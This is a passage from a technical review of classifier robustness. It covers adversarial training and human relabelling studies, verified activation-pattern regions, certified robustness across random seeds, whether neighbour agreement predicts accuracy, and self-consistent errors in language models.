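| Designed to resist changes to a few pixels | 38 | 19 | 27 |
| Binary-ABS, which rounds the pixels | 47 | 0 | 8 |
| Adversarially trained for changes up to 0.3 | 56 | 0 | 16 |

The robust classifiers did worse than the ordinary network, but the samples are small. In the middle column, 33% is only about seven images. The ordinary network in the 2019 paper agreed with people on 54% of the first kind of image and none of the second, which is no better than some of the robust classifiers.

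Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network whose developers had proved that, for 87% of test digits, it gives the right label and keeps it under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered images within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but disagreed with people on 37% (40% according to the paper's introduction). On the 50 images edited by hand, it disagreed with people on 88%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network keeps the original label, and many of the altered images no longer show that digit.

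### Why a larger radius can add errors

Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. Training for a radius above ε*(x) teaches the classifier to mislabel the input that this change produces. A smaller radius avoids this mistake, but the classifier may then react to larger changes that should not matter. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple moves the image by a straight-line distance of 19, and so does adding random noise that a person can barely see. A classifier that ignores every change of this size will give the pineapple image the same label as the original photograph.

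A perfect distance would place every input with x's true label closer to x than any input with another label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every input correctly, because the nearest example would always have the right label. The proof does not rule out smaller neighbourhoods that contain only part of a single class.

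Test accuracy may not reveal the extra errors, as a simplified version of their theoretical example shows. The true label is the sign of x₁, which is always −1/2 or 1/2. A second coordinate x₂ is −1 or 1, and its sign matches the label on 95% of the collected data but on little more than half of inputs in general. A classifier that uses only x₂ has 95% accuracy on the collected data, and no change of less than 1 per coordinate affects its output. But a change of slightly more than 1/2 to x₁ reverses the true label, so an attacker can make the classifier wrong on every input. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be a feature like x₂, since it helps to identify an 8 although it should be only weakly related to the label for handwritten digits in general.

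Tramèr and colleagues trained networks to resist changes of different sizes, up to 0.4. The larger the training radius, the less often the network's labels for the altered digits matched people's labels. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 matched people less often than an ordinary network did. The argument about ε*(x) cannot explain this, because the altered digits lie well outside such a small radius. Training evidently made the networks insensitive to some larger changes too, although protection against ordinary attacks did not extend as far. A network trained at 0.3 was 92% accurate under attacks of that size, but 7% accurate at 0.4. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images improved agreement with people's labels, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the ordinary one.

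### The choice of neighbourhood

One reply is that these failures come from badly chosen neighbourhoods and do not count against robustness itself. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than other pairs, which supports Chowdhury and Urner's case for a radius that varies with the data. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) gives each training image its own radius. On CIFAR-10, the method assigned small radii to visually confusing images, and the paper shows cases where the usual radius of 8/255 reaches an image of another class.

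In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues checked the usual CIFAR-10 radius against human judgement. Their best network was 73.71% accurate under attack and mislabelled the other 2,629 images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled these images. An image counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. On 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same new label. The benchmark counts these labels as errors, even though the images had come to look like something else.

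Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy under attack rises to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that attacks should produce only images that still fit their label. They did not ask people about the 7,371 attacked images to which the network still gave the original label. Any invariance errors, in which the network misses a real change, would be among those images. The study therefore shows that the usual radius is sometimes too large, but it does not measure how often these errors occur.

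The definition of η-robustness avoids part of this problem because it weights neighbours by how often they occur in the data. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST would not contain their altered digits. If so, these images have no effect on r(f, x). Random noise within the same limits also rarely turns one digit into another. A random neighbour can therefore be very likely to share the true label of x even when the worst neighbour does not.

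### Human tests beyond small radii

More recent studies use larger changes. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reverses the usual attack by changing an image a great deal while keeping the model's correct prediction, to study the gap between model and human. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated images that leave a network's response unchanged and asked people to classify them. People classified images made for an adversarially trained ResNet50 more accurately than those made for the standard version, so the training had made the changes the network ignores somewhat more like those people ignore. However, other networks and people still responded to some of the changes it ignored.

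In the largest of these tests for ordinary object categories, a 2026 experiment by Reznik and colleagues, robust classifiers matched human choices only at chance level. Each of the 1,008 images combined two of eight categories, such as lion and race car, and was shown to ten people. Even when all ten agreed, the two classifiers that the image was meant to make disagree matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. The design allowed for higher agreement, since in a simulation where human choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier matched them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time.

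The same classifiers did better, at 64.6% to 72.0%, on images designed to divide other pairs. Seventeen other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Much of the mismatch was therefore specific to the targeted classifier, but some remained for all the classifiers.

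Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a classifier's labels only within small neighbourhoods of natural photographs, whereas their own images can lie anywhere. People did not relabel images inside a certified region in any of these newer experiments, so the experiments extend the results of Tramèr and colleagues without replacing them.

### Whether verified regions contain new inputs

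A certificate for the neighbourhood of a training image covers a new input only if that input lies inside the neighbourhood. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that MNIST images are too far apart for this to happen. For every digit, even the two most similar images differed by well over 0.05 in some pixel, and 0.05 was the largest radius in the 2021 competition for neural network verifiers. Regions of this size around the training images therefore cover 0% of the test images.

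Larger regions soon include adversarial examples. In one case, the training image nearest to a test image was a 1 that had an adversarial example at a distance of 0.2. The adversarial example was closer to the training image than the test image was, so no verified region around the training image could include the test image. The 0% figure might not hold for a network certified at a radius of 0.4, which Geng and colleagues did not test.

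Choosing the right regions is still an open problem. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that there is no formal definition of the relevant regions, so researchers usually use the neighbourhoods of test images. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) proposes verifying a region centred on each new input as it arrives, which requires running the verifier every time.

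### Regions defined by neuron activation

Geng and colleagues propose defining regions by which of a network's neurons are active. In the networks they studied, each neuron outputs either zero or a positive number, and counts as active if the number is positive. A neural activation pattern specifies some neurons that must be active and some that must be inactive, and leaves the rest free. Two images can match the same pattern even if their pixels are very different.

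The pattern for a digit depends on a threshold δ. It lists a neuron as active if the neuron is active for at least a fraction δ of that digit's training images, and as inactive if the neuron is active for at most a fraction 1 − δ of them. Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images match it. The totals below cover all ten digits and 10,000 test images.

| δ | Images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches to another digit's pattern |
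|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

The Marabou verifier proved that the network labels every possible input matching the δ = 0.99 pattern for the digit 1 as a 1. This pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. The patterns for the other digits cover 71% to 82% of their test images, but the proof over the whole input space is only for the digit 1. At δ = 1.00, the pattern for 1 covers 99% of its test images but also includes adversarial examples.

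The evidence for colour photographs is weaker. Geng and colleagues tested seven CIFAR-10 images with known adversarial examples, combining the patterns with ordinary neighbourhoods. At ten times the original radius and with δ = 0.90, they could rule out one particular wrong label for three of the seven. The proof covers only neighbours that match the pattern, so it doesn't rule out attacks using images that don't match.

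Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, enlarge the regions by removing neurons from a pattern as long as the verifier can still complete the proof. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, they measured how much of the region for the advice "weak left" each method covered. Neighbourhoods of three known points covered 4.23%, and a pattern learned from the same points covered 10.61%. A pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36%, or 32.43% after unnecessary neurons were removed. The last two figures do not measure coverage of new inputs, because the patterns were learned from the region they were meant to cover. Verification was impractical for VGG-19, a much larger image network.

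A verified pattern describes the network's behaviour but does not guarantee that its labels are correct. In the network that rounds its pixels, the 1 and the 4 with grey strokes activate the same neurons, so any pattern that matches one also matches the other. Agreement within a pattern is also weaker evidence than agreement across paraphrases chosen without looking at the classifier, because the classifier's neurons define the region.

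Activation patterns are also specific to a single network. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) instead derives requirements from existing algorithms for the same task, so the requirements can apply to other networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still describes activation patterns as a way to reach beyond local neighbourhoods, but it studies parts of the network that carry out a computation.

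### Certified robustness across random seeds

Two networks with the same design and training data can differ in robustness because training starts from random values. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured this effect in ten small ResNets trained on MNIST and ten trained to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. Within each group, the networks differed only in the random seed. All had ordinary training, which stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images.

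For each network, Le and Cao ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. They also checked whether the same networks did well on both the first 50 images and the other 50. The table shows some of the radii they tested.

| Data | Radius | Average share of images certified (%) | Standard deviation between networks (points) | Correlation between the halves |
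|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.73 |

By contrast, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 points on the Mars images. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because Le and Cao stopped training every network at about the same accuracy. The networks may also have trained for different lengths of time, which could explain some of the spread in robustness.

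The MNIST spread looks less extreme in terms of radius. The average certified share falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 increase in radius, so a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001, or 14% of the radius. On the Mars images, most of the standard deviations are close to the roughly five points we might expect by chance from a sample of 100. Networks that hardly differ in robustness would also show a weak correlation between the halves, so the correlation of 0.31 is not good evidence that robustness fails to carry over to new images.

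Some of the variation may come from the verifier. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out that loose calculations can leave robust inputs without a certificate, and a time limit can have the same effect. The certified share may therefore depend on how easy a network is to verify as well as how robust it is.

Le and Cao compare their results with 11 papers that reported improvements of 2.04 to 9.85 points in certified robustness without confidence intervals. They argue that differences between seeds could be as large as these improvements. This is a good reason to train several networks before crediting a new method with an improvement, but it does not show that the published improvements were due to chance, because those papers used other training methods, radii and often other data.

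Despite this variation, a proof about one network remains valid for the inputs it covers as long as the network's weights stay the same. After retraining, the new network must be verified from scratch. Le and Cao also warn against training many networks and keeping the one with the best certified share, since its advantage may not carry over to other images. On MNIST it did carry over, at least between the two halves of the sample.

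The networks mislabel roughly 16% of Mars test images, and a certificate can also hold for some of these. The results do not show how much the neighbour disagreement rate varies between seeds, because one adversarial neighbour is enough to prevent certification.

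## Studies of whether neighbour agreement predicts accuracy

Renaming a classifier's labels changes its accuracy without changing its disagreement rates, but nobody trains classifiers with swapped labels in practice. Among the networks people do train, those with lower disagreement rates might be more accurate. Several groups have tested this by measuring accuracy and disagreement in large collections of trained networks.

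### Agreement across many networks

Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021), in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*, entered a competition to predict how well networks generalise. The public part of the competition used 150 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or on the house numbers of SVHN. They made neighbours of a set of training images by applying common changes, such as flipping the image, brightening it or erasing a random patch. If the predicted label changed, they added a fixed penalty to the network's score. If it stayed the same, they added the change in the probability that the network gave to it. They chose the penalties by trial and error, from 1 for extra brightness to 12 for a flip combined with stronger colours. The measure comes close to using true labels, because a change of prediction on a correctly labelled training image is usually a mistake.

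The competition judged each measure by conditional mutual information, which is how much can be learned about generalisation from the measure when training settings such as the batch size are already known. Their best entry came second, scoring 41.8 on the public networks and 10.6 on a hidden set. These scores are not correlations. The score may have dropped because the penalties suited the public networks too closely, or because the hidden networks were harder to tell apart.

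Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, measured agreement on test inputs and did without hand-set penalties. They define the neighbourhood invariance of f at x as the largest share of neighbours that get the same label:

μ(f, x) = the maximum over labels j of P( f(x′) = j | x′ ∈ N(x) ).

If x gets the most common label among its neighbours, μ(f, x) equals 1 − r(f, x). This does not hold when x gets a different label. For example, if 90% of the neighbours share one label and the other 10% share x's label, r and μ are both 0.9, so r indicates very high disagreement while μ indicates strong agreement.

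They made ten neighbours of each test input and averaged μ over the test set. Their collection contained 4,644 networks, and most of the test data came from a different source than the training data, such as reviews of another type of product. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well μ ranks networks by accuracy. This is the share of pairs of networks in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a τ of 0.8 means that μ puts 90% of pairs in the right order.

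| Test data | Neighbours | Kendall's τ | Average error of predicted accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants of ImageNet | Random mix of image changes | 0.72 | 11.9 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to fool a ResNet-50) | Random mix of image changes | 0.59 | 31.2 |
| CIFAR-10 and similar sets | Random mix of image changes | 0.77 | 3.1 |
| Digits and house numbers | Random mix of image changes | 0.64 | 5.3 |
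| Digits and house numbers | Flips and crops | −0.32 | 10.4 |
| Product reviews, small networks | Translation and back | 0.59 | 3.0 |
| Product reviews, RoBERTa | Translation and back | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| Sentence pairs, small networks | Translation and back | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | Translation and back | 0.76 | 1.1 |

Translating a text into another language and back produces a rough paraphrase, so the neighbourhoods in the last four rows are closest to those Lang and colleagues had in mind. RoBERTa is a pretrained language model. In the sentence-pair task, the network classifies one sentence as implying another, contradicting it or doing neither.

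The last column covers a harder use of μ, predicting a network's accuracy rather than ranking networks. Ng and colleagues fitted a straight line to the invariance and accuracy of other networks on the same test set, then used it to predict each new network's accuracy. Fitting the line requires true labels for that test set, but ranking by μ does not. On ImageNet-A, ranking by μ put about 79% of pairs in the right order, but the predicted accuracies were off by 31 points on average.

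The row for flips and crops shows the effect of using neighbours that do not share a true label. A mirrored 7 is no longer a clear digit, and cropping may remove the digit entirely, so even a good network changes its answer. On sentence pairs from clinical notes, which were very unlike the training data, τ for RoBERTa was 0.53 when the neighbours came from back-translation and 0.01 when they came from replacing random words. Changing one word can turn an implication into a contradiction, but it usually leaves a glowing review positive.

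The correlation between μ and accuracy also depends on distance from the training data. Ng and colleagues trained 200 small networks to recognise whether points lie inside a sphere in 16 dimensions, using points near its north pole. As the test points moved away from the pole, the correlation fell, and it was close to zero at 45 degrees and negative beyond that. In the worst case, a network gives all distant inputs the same label, so μ equals 1.

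Using one neighbour per input ranked the networks nearly as well as using a hundred, as expected when the measure is averaged over inputs. Larger test sets improved the ranking. Some of the correlation between agreement and accuracy may come from how the researchers made their networks differ. They trained some of the language networks on partly random labels, which probably lowers both accuracy and agreement.

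Larger changes to an image can also rank networks. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, rotated images by 90, 180 or 270 degrees or removed their colour, and tested 150 ImageNet classifiers and 90 CIFAR-10 classifiers. Their score, effective invariance, is

√(p p′) if x and x′ get the same label, and 0 otherwise,

where p and p′ are the network's confidences, the probabilities it gives to the label. Two matching predictions with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 score 0.6.

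When the images were rotated to measure this score, its ordinary correlation with a rescaled accuracy was above 0.915 on every ImageNet test set in the main comparison. When colour was removed instead, the correlation was above 0.84. On two test sets where more than half of the networks were less than 20% accurate, the rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.86. A similar relation held for individual networks across many corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images, so a fall in the score can be a sign that a network is doing worse on new data.

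The score includes confidence, so these correlations do not measure agreement alone. Deng and colleagues also tried plain agreement, the share of images that keep their label. It clearly tracked accuracy on the usual ImageNet test images, but on drawings, artworks and other unusual images it tracked accuracy less closely than effective invariance did. In the ImageNet experiments of Ng and colleagues, a method based on confidence ranked networks better than μ on the usual test images (τ of about 0.94 against 0.85) but much worse on ImageNet-A (about 0.2 against 0.59).

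### Datasets where the correlation breaks down

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested neighbourhood invariance on 27 image datasets, as part of a comparison of ten methods on 1,444 trained models. The rank correlation between neighbourhood invariance and accuracy was above 0.7 on 15 datasets and below zero on four. The table shows some of the best and worst results. The last column is for a method that uses agreement between different networks on the same image, instead of one network's agreement across neighbours.

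| Dataset | Test images | Agreement across neighbours | Agreement between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | Objects against new backgrounds | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen to fool a ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| iWildCam | Animals at new camera sites | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| CelebA | Mostly blond men | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from a new hospital | −0.51 | −0.64 |
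| RxRx1 | Cells from new laboratory batches | −0.54 | 0.98 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays of the worst-served patient group | −0.79 | −0.53 |

The correlation between neighbour agreement and accuracy can disappear on CelebA. Most blond people in its training images are women, so a network can learn to predict hair colour partly from signs of a person's sex. It then labels blond men "not blond" with high confidence. Cropping or brightening a photograph does not make a man look like a woman, so the altered images get the same wrong label. A network that relies more heavily on this shortcut could have higher neighbour agreement and lower accuracy on blond men.

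Yu and colleagues checked whether the narrow test group caused the failures. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they tested one kind of object at a time, with no such misleading associations in the training data. The rank correlations for neighbourhood invariance stayed between 0.76 and 0.85. They conclude that misleading associations in the training data play a key role in the failures.

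The RxRx1 result also shows that different kinds of agreement carry different information. Ranking the networks by self-agreement gave an order negatively correlated with their accuracy ranking, while agreement between networks ranked them almost perfectly. On the tissue slides and X-rays, both methods' rankings correlated negatively with accuracy.

### Ranking networks and judging one prediction

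A strong correlation between agreement and accuracy across networks may not help in judging whether a particular prediction is right. Suppose that a network with accuracy a keeps its label on a share a of the neighbours of every input, whether the label is right or wrong. Average agreement then ranks such networks perfectly by accuracy, but within each network r(f, x) is the same at every input, so it cannot separate right labels from wrong ones.

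Disagreement can also identify the mistakes within each network but rank the networks wrongly by accuracy. Suppose network A is right on 90% of inputs, with a disagreement rate of 0.10 on those and 0.30 on its mistakes. Network B is right on 80%, with rates of 0.02 and 0.06. In each network, a suitable threshold separates every mistake from the correct labels. But B has a lower average rate than A, 0.028 against 0.12, even though it is less accurate. The two networks also need different thresholds, since a rate of 0.10 means a correct label in A but would be unusually high in B.

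A correlation between agreement and accuracy among ordinary networks is also poor evidence about a network trained specifically to give neighbouring inputs the same label. Ordinary training rewards correct labels, and agreement grows because features that identify an object tend to survive small changes to the image. Training that rewards agreement directly can raise it in other ways. For example, a constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, reaches maximum agreement without learning anything. The adversarially trained network of Robey and colleagues is a milder case, since it was more robust but less accurate than their ordinary network.

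Deng and colleagues found a similar departure when they added 14 ResNet-50 networks trained on heavily altered images, five of them through adversarial training. These networks followed a linear trend on the usual test images and on artistic renditions, but deviated from it on ImageNet-A. Deng and colleagues also warn that networks designed to ignore rotation may not fit the correlation for rotated neighbours.

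Ng and colleagues report more reassuring evidence, but on a narrower question. Among 81 ImageNet networks with standard training, τ was 0.76, and among 74 trained with altered images or other methods for improving robustness, it was 0.65. On small image datasets, training with flips and crops hardly changed how well agreement across flips and crops ranked the networks. These figures compare networks only within each group, so they do not show whether a specially trained network is as accurate as an ordinary one with the same μ, which someone choosing between them would need to know. Even networks that differ only in their random seed can vary widely in certified robustness while having nearly the same accuracy.

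### Neighbours and the confidence of a prediction

At a single input, one can ask whether agreement among neighbours makes the model's confidence more accurate. Horowitz and Gal studied this with their training penalty, which pulls the predicted probabilities of neighbouring inputs together. Write c(x) for the confidence at x and a(x) for the true probability that the predicted label is correct. The calibration error at x is |c(x) − a(x)|. For two neighbours x and x′,

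|c(x′) − a(x′)| ≤ |c(x) − a(x)| + |c(x) − c(x′)| + |a(x) − a(x′)|.

An accurate confidence at x therefore limits the error at x′ if the last two terms are small. The penalty directly affects only the difference in confidence. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 at both inputs, but it is right with probability 0.9 at x and 0.6 at x′. The neighbours agree perfectly, but the confidence at x′ is too high by 0.3.

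They also worked out when averaging the confidences of two neighbours helps. Let e(x) = c(x) − a(x), and assume that both inputs always get the same label. Averaging lowers the expected sum of the two squared errors exactly when

(a(x) − a(x′))² < E[ (e(x) − e(x′))² ],

where E is the average over training runs. For example, let a be 0.7 at both inputs and let the confidences be 0.85 and 0.95. Averaging sets both to 0.90, which lowers the sum of squared errors only from 0.085 to 0.080. The model is still overconfident by 0.2 at each input, because averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between neighbours.

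Horowitz and Gal compared the penalty with ordinary training in eleven settings, covering image, text and tabular data. Their main measure was log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the true label. The penalty lowered log loss in all eleven settings and raised accuracy in nine. In the five image settings, it also made confidence better at distinguishing correct predictions from incorrect ones.

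The initial level of agreement among neighbours did not predict how much the penalty helped. About 68% of linked inputs had matching labels before the penalty began, both for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and for a network on the tabular dataset Helena. Log loss then fell by 8.6% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Helena. Horowitz and Gal suggest that the image network had more scope to change its features, while shallower networks may have satisfied the penalty by adjusting their output probabilities and still making the same errors.

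They also compared a penalty of constant strength with one that they gradually reduced. On the two ResNet-50 networks where they measured agreement, neighbours agreed more closely under the constant penalty. Yet the gradually reduced penalty gave higher accuracy and lower log loss in all four CIFAR settings. The choice of neighbours also affected log loss, which was higher in all three tests when inputs were linked at random than when they were linked to their nearest neighbours.

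When some training labels were wrong, the penalty brought average confidence closer to average accuracy in all four tests but lowered the log loss in only one. This suggests that smoothing alone may not correct for wrong labels.

### Changing the model instead of the input

A prediction can also be robust to errors in the model itself. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, keep the input fixed and ask how far the model's learned probabilities can move before its label may change. That distance is the robustness value of the prediction. In the simplest case, a model ignores its input and gives two labels the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. If one moves a fraction δ of the whole distribution onto the second label, the labels tie when

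0.7(1 − δ) = 0.3(1 − δ) + δ,

so the robustness value is about 0.29.

One study tested robustness values on 11 datasets by discarding the least robust predictions and measuring accuracy on the rest. For generative forests, a probabilistic relative of random forests, average accuracy was about 84% with a tenth of the predictions discarded and just over 90% with nine tenths discarded. When three standard uncertainty measures were used instead to choose which nine tenths to discard, accuracy reached only 81%. A fourth measure, which requires retraining the model many times, reached 92%. For naive Bayes classifiers, the differences between the methods were small.

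These tests concern single predictions, so they are closer to practical use than a ranking of networks. But they provide little evidence about r(f, x), because a label that stays the same when the model's probabilities change may still change under a paraphrase or a small shift in the input.

### Consistent errors in language models

A language model can also give different answers to the same wording of a question, because it usually draws each word at random from its predicted probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, so it is a fixed function f, and r(f, x) is the chance that a random paraphrase changes the answer. Repeated sampling at a higher temperature instead measures how much the answer varies for one wording.

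How often a model's answers differ between repeated samples for the same wording doesn't determine how often they differ between wordings, or vice versa. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model answers "yes" to a given wording with probability p. Two samples for that wording differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For two wordings picked independently, the probability is higher on average by twice the variance of p between wordings. If half of the wordings always produce "yes" and the others always produce "no", repeated samples never differ, but answers to two random wordings differ half of the time. If p is 0.5 for every wording, samples differ half of the time whether or not the wording changes.

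Ng and colleagues' back-translation results show that agreement across rough paraphrases can rank text classifiers, but they don't show how often an answer that stays the same across every paraphrase is wrong.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers using repeated samples. They asked models science and trivia questions, took each model's answer at temperature 0, and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They call an error self-consistent if the first answer is wrong and all 15 samples share its meaning.

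This standard is less strict than it may seem. By the same calculation as for neighbours, 15 matching samples only show with 95% confidence that other answers come up less than 18% of the time. The low temperature also masks uncertainty by making samples agree more often. If a one-word answer has probability 0.8 at temperature 1 and its only rival has 0.2, temperature 0.5 raises the answer's probability to 0.94. The chance that all 15 samples match it rises from about 4% to 40%.

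Tan and colleagues counted errors for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, so they made up a growing share of the remaining mistakes. All nine models date from 2024, and the trend may differ in today's much stronger models.

Consistent answers from larger models are not necessarily less reliable. If a small and a large model each make 10 self-consistent errors on 100 questions, but the small model gives 40 consistent right answers and the large one gives 75, then a consistent answer is wrong 20% of the time for the small model and 12% of the time for the large one. Someone deciding whether to trust a consistent answer needs this error rate, which depends on the number of consistent right answers as well as the number of consistent errors.

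They then tested methods for detecting errors in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of results across these models and both sets of questions. Each figure is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detection method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
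|---|---|---|
| Variation in meaning between samples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, with a second model's internal state added | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The method in the first row fails almost entirely because of how the researchers chose the errors. If every sample has the same meaning, there is no variation to detect, so a right answer can only look as safe as a wrong one or more suspicious. The results in the next three rows are more informative because those methods also did worse on self-consistent errors, even though they don't depend on variation between samples. The classifiers in the last two rows did best, but they had to learn from answers already marked right or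 wrong.

A second model helped because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. On the rest, Llama could have been right, consistently wrong in another way or inconsistent. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore often signal a possible error, but it wouldn't show which answer to believe.

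For the method in the last row, Tan and colleagues feed the first model's answer into a second model instead of comparing answers. A trained classifier then predicts from the second model's internal state whether the answer is wrong. On Qwen2.5-7B's science answers, the detection score for self-consistent errors was 0.825 using only that model's own internal state. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Qwen raised the score to 0.836, and adding a Llama of the same size raised it to 0.845, although each small model alone scored only about 0.81. With Llama 3.1-70B as the second model, the score was 0.879.

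No comparison of the two models' answers would catch the 9.6% of errors that both repeat. Tan and colleagues suggest that consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data. Models trained on similar text could easily share those misconceptions.
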